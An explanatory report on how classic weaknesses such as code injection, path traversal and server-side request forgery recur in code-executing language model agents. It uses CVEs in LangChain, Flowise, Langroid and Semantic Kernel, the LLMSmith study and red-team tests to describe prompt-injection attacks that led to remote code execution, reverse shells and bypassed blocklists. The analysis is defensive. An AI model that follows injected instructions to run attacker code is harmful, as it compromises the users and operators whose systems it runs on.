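# Classic software vulnerabilities in language model agents that execute code

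## How agents run code, and the classic weaknesses involved

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or querying a database, and receives their results. People use agents to write software, analyse data and do office work on a computer. The actions are carried out by ordinary software, such as interpreters, command shells, web clients and file stores. Programmers have made the same mistakes in that kind of software for decades, including code injection, unsafe deserialisation and path traversal. These mistakes recur in agents, but there the text that reaches the faulty component often comes from the model, which may have drawn on text that an attacker wrote.

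An attacker can exploit some of these flaws only through the model, but others can be exploited by anyone who can send the program a network request. The two kinds need different fixes, and public reports often don't distinguish between them.

### From a request to running code

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a language model as a neural network that uses probabilities learned in training to predict which character, word or sequence of words might come next. Its inputs and outputs can be prose, tables or program code, but the code it produces does nothing until another program runs it.

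An agent consists of a language model and a program around it. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the usual design, in which an execution loop calls the model and function calling connects the model's output to tools. A tool is a function or outside program that the agent can call with arguments the model supplies. One common tool is a code interpreter, which takes code as its argument and runs it.

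Take an agent that analyses spreadsheets. A shop manager uploads a file of monthly sales and asks which region grew fastest.

1. The agent program assembles one long text, the prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the manager's question, and the column names and first rows of the spreadsheet.
2. From this prompt the model produces a short Python program that loads the file and computes growth by region.
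3. The agent program finds the code in the model's output and hands it to the code interpreter.
4. The interpreter runs the code and returns what it printed: the north grew by 14 per cent, say.
5. The agent program adds that result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model either answers the manager or asks for another action, such as drawing a chart, and the loop goes round once more.

Many agents also retrieve web pages, emails or documents, and that text enters the prompt just as the spreadsheet's rows do. Throughout the loop, the model only produces text, and conventional code performs every action on the machine.

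### Where the trust boundaries lie

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the main public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a related term, the control sphere, as everything that one actor, or a group of actors under the same restrictions, can reach and do. The shop manager's sphere covers her own sales file. It should not cover other customers' files or the server's passwords, and a stranger who once typed something into a cell of her file should have no sphere on that server.

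If the agent can also save charts, convert file formats with a command-line program, fetch exchange rates from the web and store a session for the next day, data crosses a trust boundary in at least seven places.

| What crosses | Where it arrives | What the developer needs to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Cell text from the spreadsheet | The prompt | The model treats it as data and ignores any instructions in it |
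| Code from the model | The interpreter | The code does only what the developer meant to allow |
| A file name inside a conversion command | The operating system's shell | The name cannot turn into a second command |
| A file name for a chart | The file system | The file stays in the session's own folder |
| A web address for exchange rates | The agent's web client | The address belongs to the expected site |
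| A saved session | The loader that restores it | The file is genuine, and loading it cannot run code |
| A request from the network | The agent's own server | The sender is a known user |

A hostile instruction can also enter the prompt through the interpreter's output. If the printed output includes text from a table cell, that text becomes part of the second prompt, even when the first contained only column names.

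Developers cannot fully guarantee that a model treats cell text as data. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry on unsafe prompt construction, explains that a model often cannot tell malicious language in a prompt from legitimate language. A cautious design therefore assumes that the model's output may reflect an attacker's instructions, and places the firm checks after the model. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, on unvalidated model output, likewise advises keeping the model in an untrusted or unprivileged part of the system because nobody can trust its output.

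### Six old weaknesses

Programmers were forgetting the remaining checks in the table long before language models arrived. In security engineering, a sink is the operation where untrusted data does harm, such as an interpreter, a shell, a file write or a deserialiser. Most of the weaknesses below differ mainly in their sink. The first five definitions condense those in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, and the sixth comes from its *CWE-306*.

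- Code injection (CWE-94): a program builds code partly from outside input and fails to neutralise whatever in that input could change what the code does.
- Command injection (CWE-77): a program makes the same mistake with a command. Operating system command injection (CWE-78) is the narrower case in which the command goes to the operating system.
- Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502): a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data without making sure that the result will be valid. With some formats the act of loading can itself run code.
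- Path traversal (CWE-22): a program builds a file path from outside input, and the path can lead out of the folder that the developer meant to confine it to.
- Server-side request forgery (CWE-918): a server fetches a web address that someone else supplied without making sure that the request goes where it should. An attacker can use this to reach machines that only the server can see.
- Missing authentication (CWE-306): a program offers a function that requires a proven identity and never checks who is calling. The caller then gets whatever privileges the function has.

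A program can save a session by packing its internal objects into a file (serialisation) and resume it by rebuilding the objects from that file (deserialisation). Python's standard format for this, pickle, lets a stored object define how the loader should rebuild it. According to MITRE's *CWE-502*, an attacker who controls the file can use this to start a program of their choosing. MITRE also lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine learning products.

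All six weaknesses are well known. Path traversal, operating system command injection and code injection ranked in the top ten of MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

Code injection is harder to identify in an agent, because running code may be the product's purpose. The definition in MITRE's *CWE-94* depends on what code the developer intended. If the spreadsheet agent's developer wanted the model to return an arithmetic formula, and the agent passes whatever comes back to a full Python interpreter, the definition clearly applies. If the developer deliberately offered a general code interpreter, unfamiliar code is normal, and any fault lies in what that code can reach. The usual remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts this access. MITRE warns that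 such a sandbox limits damage to the operating system but may leave the rest of the application exposed.

Unit 42 tested several of these flaws on an investment assistant that it built for the purpose. One agent passed the user's requests to two others, which handled news and the user's share portfolio with tools that included a web reader, a database and a code interpreter. The researchers built the assistant twice, on the open-source frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same nine attack scenarios against both versions. In one scenario, the attacker asked for a summary of a "news" site whose address was inside the private network, and the web reader could fetch it. This attack, called server-side request forgery, needed no special instruction to get past the model. In another, the attacker used the code interpreter to read credentials from a folder that the host machine shared with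 it.

Unit 42 attributed most of the problems to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and found neither framework at fault. The researchers designed the assistant themselves, so the exercise shows that such flaws can arise in a plausible agent, but not how common they are.

### Weakness, attack, effect and payload

"Code injection", "prompt injection", "remote code execution" and "reverse shell" mean different things, but reports on agent security use them almost interchangeably, often in the same headline.

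A weakness is a type of mistake in design or code, such as code injection, that can lead to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product. An attack is what an adversary does to exploit a vulnerability. Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. An effect is what the attacker gains, such as remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. Advisories describe this effect in the most alarming terms. A payload is the code or data that the attacker delivers to produce the effect. One example is a reverse shell, an outbound connection from a compromised machine that gives the attacker a command line on it. Analysts also describe a reverse shell as attacker behaviour, because intruders open one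 after they get in.

All four can occur in one incident. Suppose a customer types an instruction into the comment field of an order form, and the comment ends up in the manager's spreadsheet. The agent's developer expected the model to write a formula, but the model follows the customer's instruction and writes a program. The agent runs the program on the server, and the program opens a connection to the customer's computer. The attack is prompt injection, the weakness is code injection, the effect is remote code execution, and the payload is a reverse shell.

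Each name suggests a different remedy. A filter for suspicious comments may stop this customer but miss another who words the instruction differently. Blocking outbound connections stops the reverse shell, but the injected program can still delete files. If the developer replaces the interpreter with a parser that accepts only arithmetic, no comment can cause a program to run by this route, though the model might still give the manager a wrong answer.

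The same attack or outcome can involve different weaknesses, or no coding mistake at all. MITRE describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many different weaknesses. Remote code execution can result from code injection, command injection or unsafe deserialisation, so a developer who sees an advisory titled "remote code execution in product X" learns how serious the problem is but almost nothing about where to look. A reverse shell can occur without any coding mistake, as when a user installs a malicious skill (a package that adds an ability to an agent) whose author included the shell deliberately.

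The confusion is older than language models. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, a September 2026 anniversary report, says that before the CWE catalogue existed, some descriptions of software flaws focused on the method of attack or the consequence and left out the condition that made the attack possible. MITRE is still revising its terms, and in the catalogue's latest version it moved "command injection" out of the title of *CWE-77* and labelled it an "attack-oriented phrase" for the weakness, noting that people often use it to mean operating system command injection. The everyday phrase "code injection" is just as ambiguous, but with a CWE number attached it means the mistake in the program.

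Common attacks are harder to separate from the weaknesses they exploit in AI products. MITRE acknowledged in April 2026 that this was still difficult, partly because much of the recent research has focused on attacks. But MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities trace back to weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

### Second-order injection

In the simplest injection, an attacker sends hostile input and the program passes it straight to the sink. In second-order injection, the input first goes through an intermediate store or component. The textbook case involves SQL, the language of database queries. Someone registers on a website under a name that contains a fragment of SQL, and the site saves the name correctly. Later, another part of the site reads the name back, trusts it because it came from the site's own database, and pastes it into a new query, where the fragment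 takes effect.

A model can pass an attacker's input to a vulnerable component, as a database does in second-order SQL injection. MITRE makes this comparison in a note on gaps in current research. It says that many real-world vulnerabilities related to prompt injection appear to be typical injection flaws, except that the vulnerable component gets its input from the model's output instead of directly from the adversary.

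MITRE's glossary divides the path of an injection into four points. At the interaction point, the program takes in outside data. In the spreadsheet agent, this is the code that reads the cells. At the crossover point, a check fails, so the data lacks a property that later code relies on. This happens when the agent accepts the model's output as a formula without checking that it is one. At the trigger point, the agent hands that output to the interpreter and can no longer prevent the harm. At the activation point, the interpreter runs the payload. The model sits between the first two points, and all four are in conventional code that a programmer can inspect and change.

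The analogy has limits, because a database returns the name exactly as the attacker typed it, whereas a model may paraphrase hostile text, ignore it or refuse to act on it, and may respond differently the next time. Whether an attacker can exploit a given sink may therefore depend on which model the agent uses. One example is a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon service for agent-assisted programming. In a November 2026 record, a copy of which is published by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, Amazon states that a remote attacker who had not logged in might have been able to run commands in a subscriber's hosted development environment through crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user. The flaw arose in combination with particular models, and Amazon names five as examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. The record carries two labels, CWE-78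 for operating system command injection and CWE-1427 for the handling of the prompt. Amazon has since fixed the service, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation.

The analogy also gives little help when no sink mishandles its input. In one of Unit 42's scenarios, a malicious web page made the assistant leak a user's conversation history, and the researchers suggested stricter instructions and content filtering as defences. In another, the assistant's tool let one user see another's data by changing a reference number, and the researchers recommended only scanning the tool for vulnerabilities. The same table lists both scenarios under "prompt injection", but a developer would have to work on quite different parts of the system to prevent them.

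### CWE, CVE and CVSS

Vulnerability reports often refer to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, each with a number. According to MITRE, it grew out of an attempt to sort more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into about 290 types. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October, lists 956 weaknesses.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public system of identifiers for vulnerabilities in specific products. A CVE record usually lists the affected versions and often includes one or more CWE numbers for the cause. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that the year's CVE count had passed 67,000 by mid-September 2026, with a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December, and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research.

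CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or more count as critical. The base score combines how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access or user action the attack requires, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not estimate how likely an attack is, and it has no field for whether a language model must act before the attack can succeed.

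## LangChain's maths chain: model output run as code

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications around language models. Its LLMMathChain component had a flaw, CVE-2023-29374, that scored 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, although an attacker can exploit it only by getting a language model to write the harmful code. LangChain calls such a component a chain. A chain puts the user's input into a longer prompt, sends the prompt to a model, and uses the output to start another action, such as a database query. LLMMathChain answered questions like what the first six Fibonacci numbers add up to. Models of that period often got sums wrong, so the chain prompted the model to write Python code, then ran the code in a Python interpreter to do the arithmetic.

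### From a question to the interpreter

The flow from the user's text to running code had five steps.

1. A user typed a question into an application built on the chain.
2. The chain placed the question in a prompt template, a fixed text that told the model to express the problem as code.
3. The model returned some Python.
4. The chain passed that Python to `exec`, a built-in function that runs whatever Python code it receives.
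5. The chain turned the result into an answer for the user.

The chain should have checked before the fourth step that the code was only a calculation, but it did not. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* traces the omission to an assumption that the template would keep the model's output to mathematics. The developers had in effect treated the model as a trusted part of the system, even though anyone who could type a question could influence its output. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI products to find their weaknesses, showed that a user could make the model return code of the user's choosing, which the chain would then run.

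The team used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, and expected that an attacker would need slightly different wording for other models. Whatever the model, every installation passed its output to the interpreter without checking it. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), lists the attack (prompt injection), the effect (running arbitrary code) and the sink (`exec`), but not the missing check.

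NVIDIA found the same pattern in two other LangChain chains. One fetched data from web services, which allowed server-side request forgery, and the other ran database queries, which allowed SQL injection. In all three, the model processed the user's input, and the chain passed the model's output to a sensitive operation without checking it.

Several people found the maths flaw independently. The first report appeared on LangChain's public issue tracker on 30 January 2023, and two more followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it. MITRE published the record on 5 April, listing versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA reports that version 0.0.141 stopped the exploit its team used.

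### Replacing the interpreter

To fix this, LangChain later changed the chain to pass the model's expression to NumExpr, a Python library for fast numerical calculation. The only names the chain supplies are pi and e. According to NumExpr's user guide, an expression may contain arithmetic, comparison and bitwise operators, and a set of functions such as sine, logarithm and square root. None of them opens a file or starts a program, so an attacker with full control of the model should be able to do nothing worse through the chain than produce a wrong answer.

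According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, the library called `eval`, Python's built-in function for evaluating any Python expression, so an attacker could still run code through the replacement. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* describes this problem for LLMMathChain in LangChain 0.0.245. NumExpr's maintainers added an input check in version 2.8.5, explaining that numerous projects seemed to be using the library to parse user input. Their wording suggests that they had written NumExpr for programmers who trusted their own expressions, while LangChain was relying on it as a security barrier. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists 0.0.308 as the patched LangChain version and adds that NumExpr is optional for LangChain.

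By then LangChain (2023) had also created a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, which it announced on 31 July, and said that it had moved into it all the components that had led to CVEs. This made the risk easier to see, but the components remained available and more flaws followed. Safety's *langchain-experimental*, a list of known vulnerabilities in the package, includes a 2023 fix that attackers could bypass and a newer symbolic mathematics chain that passed untrusted input to SymPy, a Python algebra library. The SymPy function also used `eval` internally, so LangChain had made nearly the same mistake with a different mathematics library.

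The original chain still exists, but LangChain's *LLMMathChain* documentation lists it as deprecated and due for removal in version 2.0.0. LangChain suggests using a calculator tool built on NumExpr instead.

### The LLMSmith study

LangChain was one of many frameworks that ran code written by a model. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a tool called LLMSmith to search 11 of these frameworks for remote code execution (RCE) flaws. They posted a first version of the paper in 2023, with different counts, and presented the final version at a computer security conference in October 2024.

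LLMSmith traces calls backwards from functions that run code, such as `exec` and `eval`, which are known as sinks. It finds the files in which their names appear and identifies the functions in those files that call a sink. It then looks for the callers of those functions, and continues until it reaches a public function that an application developer would use directly. This gives a call chain from the public function to the sink. The tool does not track how data moves along the chain, so the researchers checked by hand whether an outsider's text could reach the sink.

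The tool extracted 51 call chains in about 44 seconds, and the researchers could use 44 of them to run arbitrary code. PyCG, a general-purpose tool for mapping Python function calls, found only 13, and produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours. Some of the other seven chains failed because an attacker could not control what reached the sink, and others because the framework had a protective measure.

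The manual checks found 20 vulnerabilities across the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Auto-GPT had two call chains leading to a sink, but it was the only framework with no vulnerabilities because it ran the generated code in a container, a sandbox that separates a program from the host machine.

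Of the 20 flaws found in the study, which was designed around prompt injection, an attacker can trigger 17 through a prompt. The model plays no part in attacks on the other three, which would exist without it. Two of them need only a malicious file that the framework loads, and one needs a direct request to a programming interface.

Liu and colleagues looked for public web applications that might be built on the vulnerable functions, to find out whether the flaws mattered in practice. Searching GitHub for six such functions led them to 453 code repositories and eventually to 24 working applications with open source code. They found another 27 applications through keyword searches of app directories and social networks, but had no source code for most of these.

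The researchers tested each application in stages. They first checked that it worked. Some applications returned convincing output for programs they had never run, so the researchers next asked for results that a model could not plausibly produce without running code, such as the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string. They then tried to get the application to run a system command, contact an outside machine, and finally open a reverse shell.

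| Result | Applications out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Passed the test for real code execution | 20 |
| Let the researchers run code on the server | 16 |
| Gave them a reverse shell | 14 |
| Let them gain full administrator rights | 4 |
| Open to SQL injection only | 1 |

The researchers exploited 17 of the 51 applications, a third of the total, but that share is hard to interpret. They had picked applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, which pushes the figure up. But 13 of the 34 failures were applications that malfunctioned and another 10 could not run code, which pushes it down. The figure for applications that passed the code-execution test, 16 of 20, is probably more informative. It comes from a small group of early applications, many of them experimental, so it is weak evidence about agents in 2026.

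Attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications with open source code and 3 of the 27 with closed source code. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the advantage of being able to read the code, but part of it arises because nine of the closed applications could not run code at all, compared with one of the open ones.

The researchers needed no evasion in seven of the 16 applications with remote code execution. In another seven they had to get round the model's instructions or safety training, and in the other two, restrictions on the code. Some frameworks had an unplanned defence. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables, surrounded each question with such a long template that a short hostile request often had no effect on the model. Different wording overcame this, so a developer could not have relied on it.

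### Langroid and Flowise

Developers were still making the same mistake after the study appeared. Langroid, another Python framework for language model applications, has an agent called LanceDocChatAgent that answers questions about documents. The agent follows a query plan, which can include a calculation on a table of data. Before Langroid version 0.53.15, the agent passed that calculation to the `eval` function of pandas, a Python data-analysis library. An attacker who influenced the plan might be able to run commands on the host machine, according to *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, a May 2025 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 and classifies it as code injection (CWE-94).

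Langroid's developers fixed the flaw by filtering the input for the most common kinds of attack and added warnings to the documentation. They disclosed a matching flaw in a second agent, TableChatAgent, on the same day and fixed it the same way. A 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues had already listed a code execution flaw in TableChatAgent. That agent's filter later failed because an error in its code let an attacker bypass it. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* lists version 0.59.32 as the one that fixed this error.

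Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building language model applications, had a similar flaw in its CSV Agent, which answers questions about tables stored as comma-separated values. The agent puts a visitor's question into a prompt, and the model writes a Python script to answer it. The server runs the script after a validation function checks it against a list of forbidden code. The flaw, now numbered CVE-2026-70477, let an attacker use prompt injection to make the model write a malicious script that passed this check. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory released on 9 September by a programme that reports flaws to software makers, states that the attacker did not need to log in. The script ran with the rights of the account that operated the Flowise service.

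NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), dated 4 August, lists version 3.1.3 as the fix. It gives a severity score of 9.5, although it also rates the attack's complexity as high. GitHub supplied both the record and the score, and NVD had not made its own assessment.

This was the second such flaw in the same part of Flowise within months. The first, CVE-2026-41264, became public on 21 April 2026, and Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.0. The weakness was an incomplete list of forbidden code, according to Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting flowise-components package, versions &lt;3.1.0* (2026). Flowise received the report of the second flaw two days after that disclosure, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) shows that the researchers had tested version 3.1.1, which already contained the first fix.

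An attacker could exploit a third flaw in the same agent without involving the model. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV_Agent customReadCSV Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a logged-in user could supply a string that Flowise did not properly validate before using it in Python code that it ran. Zero Day Initiative placed this flaw in the same method as CVE-2026-70477. A better prompt or a more cautious model might have made CVE-2026-70477 harder to exploit, but would not have helped with the third flaw.

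### What each remedy guarantees

Developers in these cases tried three remedies: an evaluator that accepts only calculations, a list of forbidden code, and a sandbox.

For a narrow task such as arithmetic, the restricted evaluator offers the strongest guarantee. If it parses the model's text itself and accepts only numbers, a few operators and some named functions, an attacker could still tie up the server with an enormous calculation but could not run a program. The guarantee fails if the evaluator passes the text to a general interpreter, as NumExpr did. A developer who adopts a library for this purpose therefore needs to check how it evaluates text internally, because a list of supported functions in the user guide is not enough to rule this out.

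In later advice drawn from its assessments of AI products, NVIDIA's red team recommends a broader form of the same idea. The application determines the intended action from the model's output, then calls one of a fixed set of developer-approved functions. This works well if the developer can predict what users will ask for, so it suits a shop's order-tracking assistant better than an agent that must analyse any spreadsheet in any way its owner might want.

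Lists of forbidden code are attractive because the developer can keep the general interpreter and reject only scripts that contain certain words or structures. Such a list blocks only the forms on it. Python offers many ways to write the same action, and its objects and libraries give indirect access to one another, so blocking the obvious route to a dangerous function may leave several others open. An attacker needs only one route that the list misses, and new libraries can add more. The code that enforces the list can also contain mistakes, as Langroid's did.

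These lists have a poor record. Liu and colleagues bypassed PandasAI's own restrictions on keywords and functions, as well as a fix that LlamaIndex had introduced. LangChain, Langroid and Flowise each released a similar fix that someone later bypassed. A strict list can also block legitimate use. NumExpr's maintainers had to adjust theirs in the next release because it blocked numbers in ordinary scientific notation. A list may still be useful as a second layer against careless attacks, but NVIDIA warns that attackers can disguise a command well enough to pass such guardrails, even when the call to `exec` or `eval` is deep inside a library.

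A sandbox does not need to recognise malicious code, so it suits an agent that needs a general interpreter. But if the developer puts passwords, other customers' files or an open network connection inside the sandbox, the attacker's code can use them without escaping. Sandboxes can also have flaws that let code escape. Other researchers had found a way out of Auto-GPT's container (CVE-2023-37273) before Liu and colleagues tested it.

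Two applications in the LLMSmith study ran the generated code in the visitor's own browser, using a version of Python called Pyodide. Liu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental solution to remote code execution, and it does keep the code off the server, but it protects the visitor less completely. If a hostile instruction came from a file that somebody else wrote, the resulting code runs in the visitor's browser and may reach whatever that web page can reach. Pyodide also supports only some Python libraries and can take a long time to load. Flowise used Pyodide too, but ran it on the server without a sandbox, so the server was not isolated from the generated code.

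### When running code is the product

A maintainer might reply that these reports describe products working as designed. LangChain's documentation describes LLMMathChain as a component that runs Python to do mathematics. LangChain (2025) also warns that parts of its experimental package may be dangerous outside a sandbox, and urges developers to consult their security team before using them in a live product. On this view, running code is not a flaw in an agent built to do it, just as carrying out commands is not a flaw in a command shell.

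For some installations that is correct. A developer who runs the maths chain on her own laptop and types in her own questions gains nothing by attacking it, because she could already run any program she liked there. The notice for Langroid's second agent, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), makes the same distinction by warning that the agent may be vulnerable if it takes input from untrusted users, as it would in a public application. The code on a public server is identical, but there a stranger gives the instructions and the code has rights that the stranger lacks.

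NVIDIA recommends that each call to an outside service run with the lowest privilege held by anyone who contributed to the prompt. On the laptop, the developer is the only contributor, so the code can have all her rights. A visitor who has not logged in to a public Flowise application has no rights on the server, yet the visitor's code ran with the service account's rights. If an employee asks an agent to analyse a stranger's spreadsheet, the stranger has also contributed to the prompt, so running the code with the employee's rights gives it too much access.

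Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent that had read a single web page from running anything on the user's computer while the page remained in its prompt, because the page's author has no rights on that computer. NVIDIA comes close to this when it advises developers, in general, not to let a tool that needs authorisation run after any other tool. Few users of a coding agent would accept such a restriction. A designer can relax the rule by confining the code to a sandbox, or by asking the user to approve each risky action, but approval helps only if the user understands what the code will do.

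LLMMathChain was meant for arithmetic, like the spreadsheet agent whose developer expected only a formula, so "code injection" accurately describes the mistake. Labels such as CWE-94 fit less well when the developer meant to accept arbitrary Python but gave it too many rights.

The objection also raises the question of who should fix the problem. A warning in a library's documentation leaves the job to the developers who build applications on the library. That is reasonable if they act on the warning, but the LLMSmith researchers found security protection in only two of the 51 applications in their sample. A library's maintainers can reach more of those developers by making the safe behaviour the default, as Langroid tried to do when it switched on its filter for everyone. They have a reason to do so even where an attack is unlikely, because a model with this kind of access can also do damage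 by mistake, as LangChain pointed out when it created the experimental package.

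## Semantic Kernel: tool arguments chosen by the model

Most tools have the model fill in a few parameters, such as a city, a file name or an order number, rather than write a program, as LangChain's maths chain did. These tools can still be vulnerable, even though the developer wrote all the code in advance, if that code uses the model's values without adequate checks. In February 2026, Microsoft disclosed two critical flaws of this kind in its own agent framework, Semantic Kernel.

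Semantic Kernel is an open-source library for connecting language models to applications. A developer marks a function as a tool, and the framework offers it to the model. Microsoft (2026) explained both flaws in a 7 May post, *When prompts become shells*. Microsoft argues that the model behaved as designed in each case, by turning language into tool calls, and that the fault lay in the framework and tools that trusted the result.

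### A city name that became code

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent they built to find hotels. The agent kept its data in the framework's in-memory vector store, which holds records with numbers that represent their meaning so that a program can search by similarity. A request for hotels in Paris went through five steps.

1. The model called the search tool with the city parameter set to "Paris".
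2. The framework pasted that word into the text of a short Python function that tests whether a hotel's city matches.
3. A validator inspected the text.
4. The framework passed the text to `eval`, which turned it into working code, and used that code to narrow down the hotels.
5. The framework ranked the remaining hotels by similarity to the request.

The mistake is in the second step, where the framework treated the city as a value but didn't prevent an attacker from including code in it. Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and added the third step to guard against it. The validator accepted only a single expression of the expected form and searched it for forbidden names, and the framework then ran the expression without Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers got past all of these measures, partly because the list of forbidden names was incomplete. With one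 prompt, they could start a program of their choice on the machine that ran the agent.

According to Microsoft, an attacker needed some way to influence the agent's input, and the agent had to use the search tool on this store with its default settings. The attack reached the faulty code through the model, but the fault did not depend on the model. An application that passed a city from a web form to the same filter would presumably have had the same problem.

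Version 1.39.4 of the Python package contains the fix. The new validator permits only listed kinds of syntax and listed function calls, and the only name the expression can use is that of the record being tested. The validator also blocks a list of forbidden attributes. This design is better than the old one because it rejects anything the developers did not anticipate. The package still generates code and then checks it, though, and matching a city does not require generated code. A function written in advance could take the city as data and compare it with each record, so that no city could change what the program does.

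The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classifies the flaw as code injection (CWE-94) and mentions neither prompts nor models. It advises people who cannot upgrade not to use the in-memory store in production. It gives a severity score of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* lists 9.9, the result of applying the CVSS formula to the ratings in the official record. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 20 February.

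Upgrading does not show whether someone had already exploited the flaw. Microsoft advises operators to work out when each agent ran a vulnerable version, then search that period for unexpected programs and outbound connections that the agent's process started.

### A download onto the wrong machine

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker bypass a sandbox without breaking it. Semantic Kernel's SessionsPythonPlugin runs the model's Python code in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud, while the agent runs on another machine, the host. The plugin also has helper functions that run on the host and copy files between it and the container.

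In the .NET version of the framework, a developer had accidentally marked the download function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose `localFilePath`, the parameter that sets where the file is saved on the host. The function passed this path to an ordinary file write without checking it, presumably because its developers expected only an application's own code to call the function.

An attacker who could inject instructions could make the agent create a file in the container and then save it almost anywhere on the host. Microsoft describes how this leads to remote code execution if the file is saved to a folder whose programs Windows runs when a user signs in. The container worked as intended, but a trusted function outside it copied the file to the host when the model called it.

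The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could have the agent copy credentials into the container.

Microsoft hid the download function from the model by removing the marking, and added a path check for developers who call the function from their own code. Wiz reports that the fix also turned uploads off by default. GitHub's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), an advisory published on 6 February, gives 1.71.0 as the fixed .NET version. Its data also list the Python package as affected before version 1.39.3, although its text discusses only .NET. The upload problem may explain the Python listing. For anyone unable to upgrade, the advisory suggests a filter that intercepts calls to the two functions and checks the path against a list of permitted paths.

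### Path traversal in file tools

The advisory classifies this flaw as path traversal (CWE-22). In path traversal, a file name usually points outside the intended folder because it uses `..` to move up to a parent folder or is an absolute path. In an agent, the model supplies the file name and may have taken it from an email or a web page.

Semantic Kernel's download function was a more extreme case because it had no chosen folder to escape from. CWE-22 is still a reasonable label for the missing path check, but it does not cover the accidental marking, which Microsoft treats as the root cause. Both mistakes had to be fixed, because removing only the marking would have left an application vulnerable if it passed a visitor's file name to the function. With only the path check added, the model could still have overwritten files inside the permitted folders.

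Microsoft's safety guidance for Agent Framework, another of its toolkits for building agents, recommends resolving a path to the absolute location it refers to, then verifying that this location is inside an allowed folder. The comparison has to go folder by folder, because a check of only the opening characters would accept a folder called "session-10" as part of "session-1". The guidance recommends against searching the path for suspicious sequences of characters. The same location can be written in many ways, so such a search is as fragile as a list of forbidden code.

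### Eight web vulnerabilities and one experiment

A model's arguments can do damage in many places besides file writes and generated filters. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) describes how each of eight classic web vulnerabilities could arise in an application that contains a model. It does not cover programs written by the model, which the LLMSmith study had already covered.

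| Vulnerability | What reaches the faulty component | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query from the model | Read-only database account and a list of allowed tables |
| Cross-site scripting | Script in the model's answer, which a browser runs | Encoding or cleaning of the answer before display |
| Template injection | Template code in the model's answer, which the server evaluates | Handling of the answer as plain data |
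| Command injection | A tool argument that becomes part of a command | Validation before the tool builds the command |
| Insecure direct object reference | The number of someone else's record | Test of whether this user may see the record |
| Cross-site request forgery | A forged request that writes to the agent's memory | Proof that the user intended the request |
| XML external entity injection | An XML document that refers to an outside file | Parser settings that disable such references |
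| Server-side request forgery | A web address | List of allowed destinations |

The first five have published examples, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed the other three by analogy. In one published case, a company's chatbot looked up any order number a visitor gave it. The software behind it didn't check who owned the order, so the chatbot disclosed other customers' email and delivery addresses.

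Request forgery differs from the other vulnerabilities because the model plays no part in the initial attack. A malicious web page causes the victim's browser to store a false entry in an assistant's memory, such as the wrong account for payments. The model causes harm later, when it reads the entry and treats it as true.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested only server-side request forgery. They built a concert website called TicketOracle, whose chatbot had one tool, a function that fetched any web address the model gave it. The same server ran an administrative service that accepted requests only from the server itself, so the chatbot's tool could contact it but an outsider could not.

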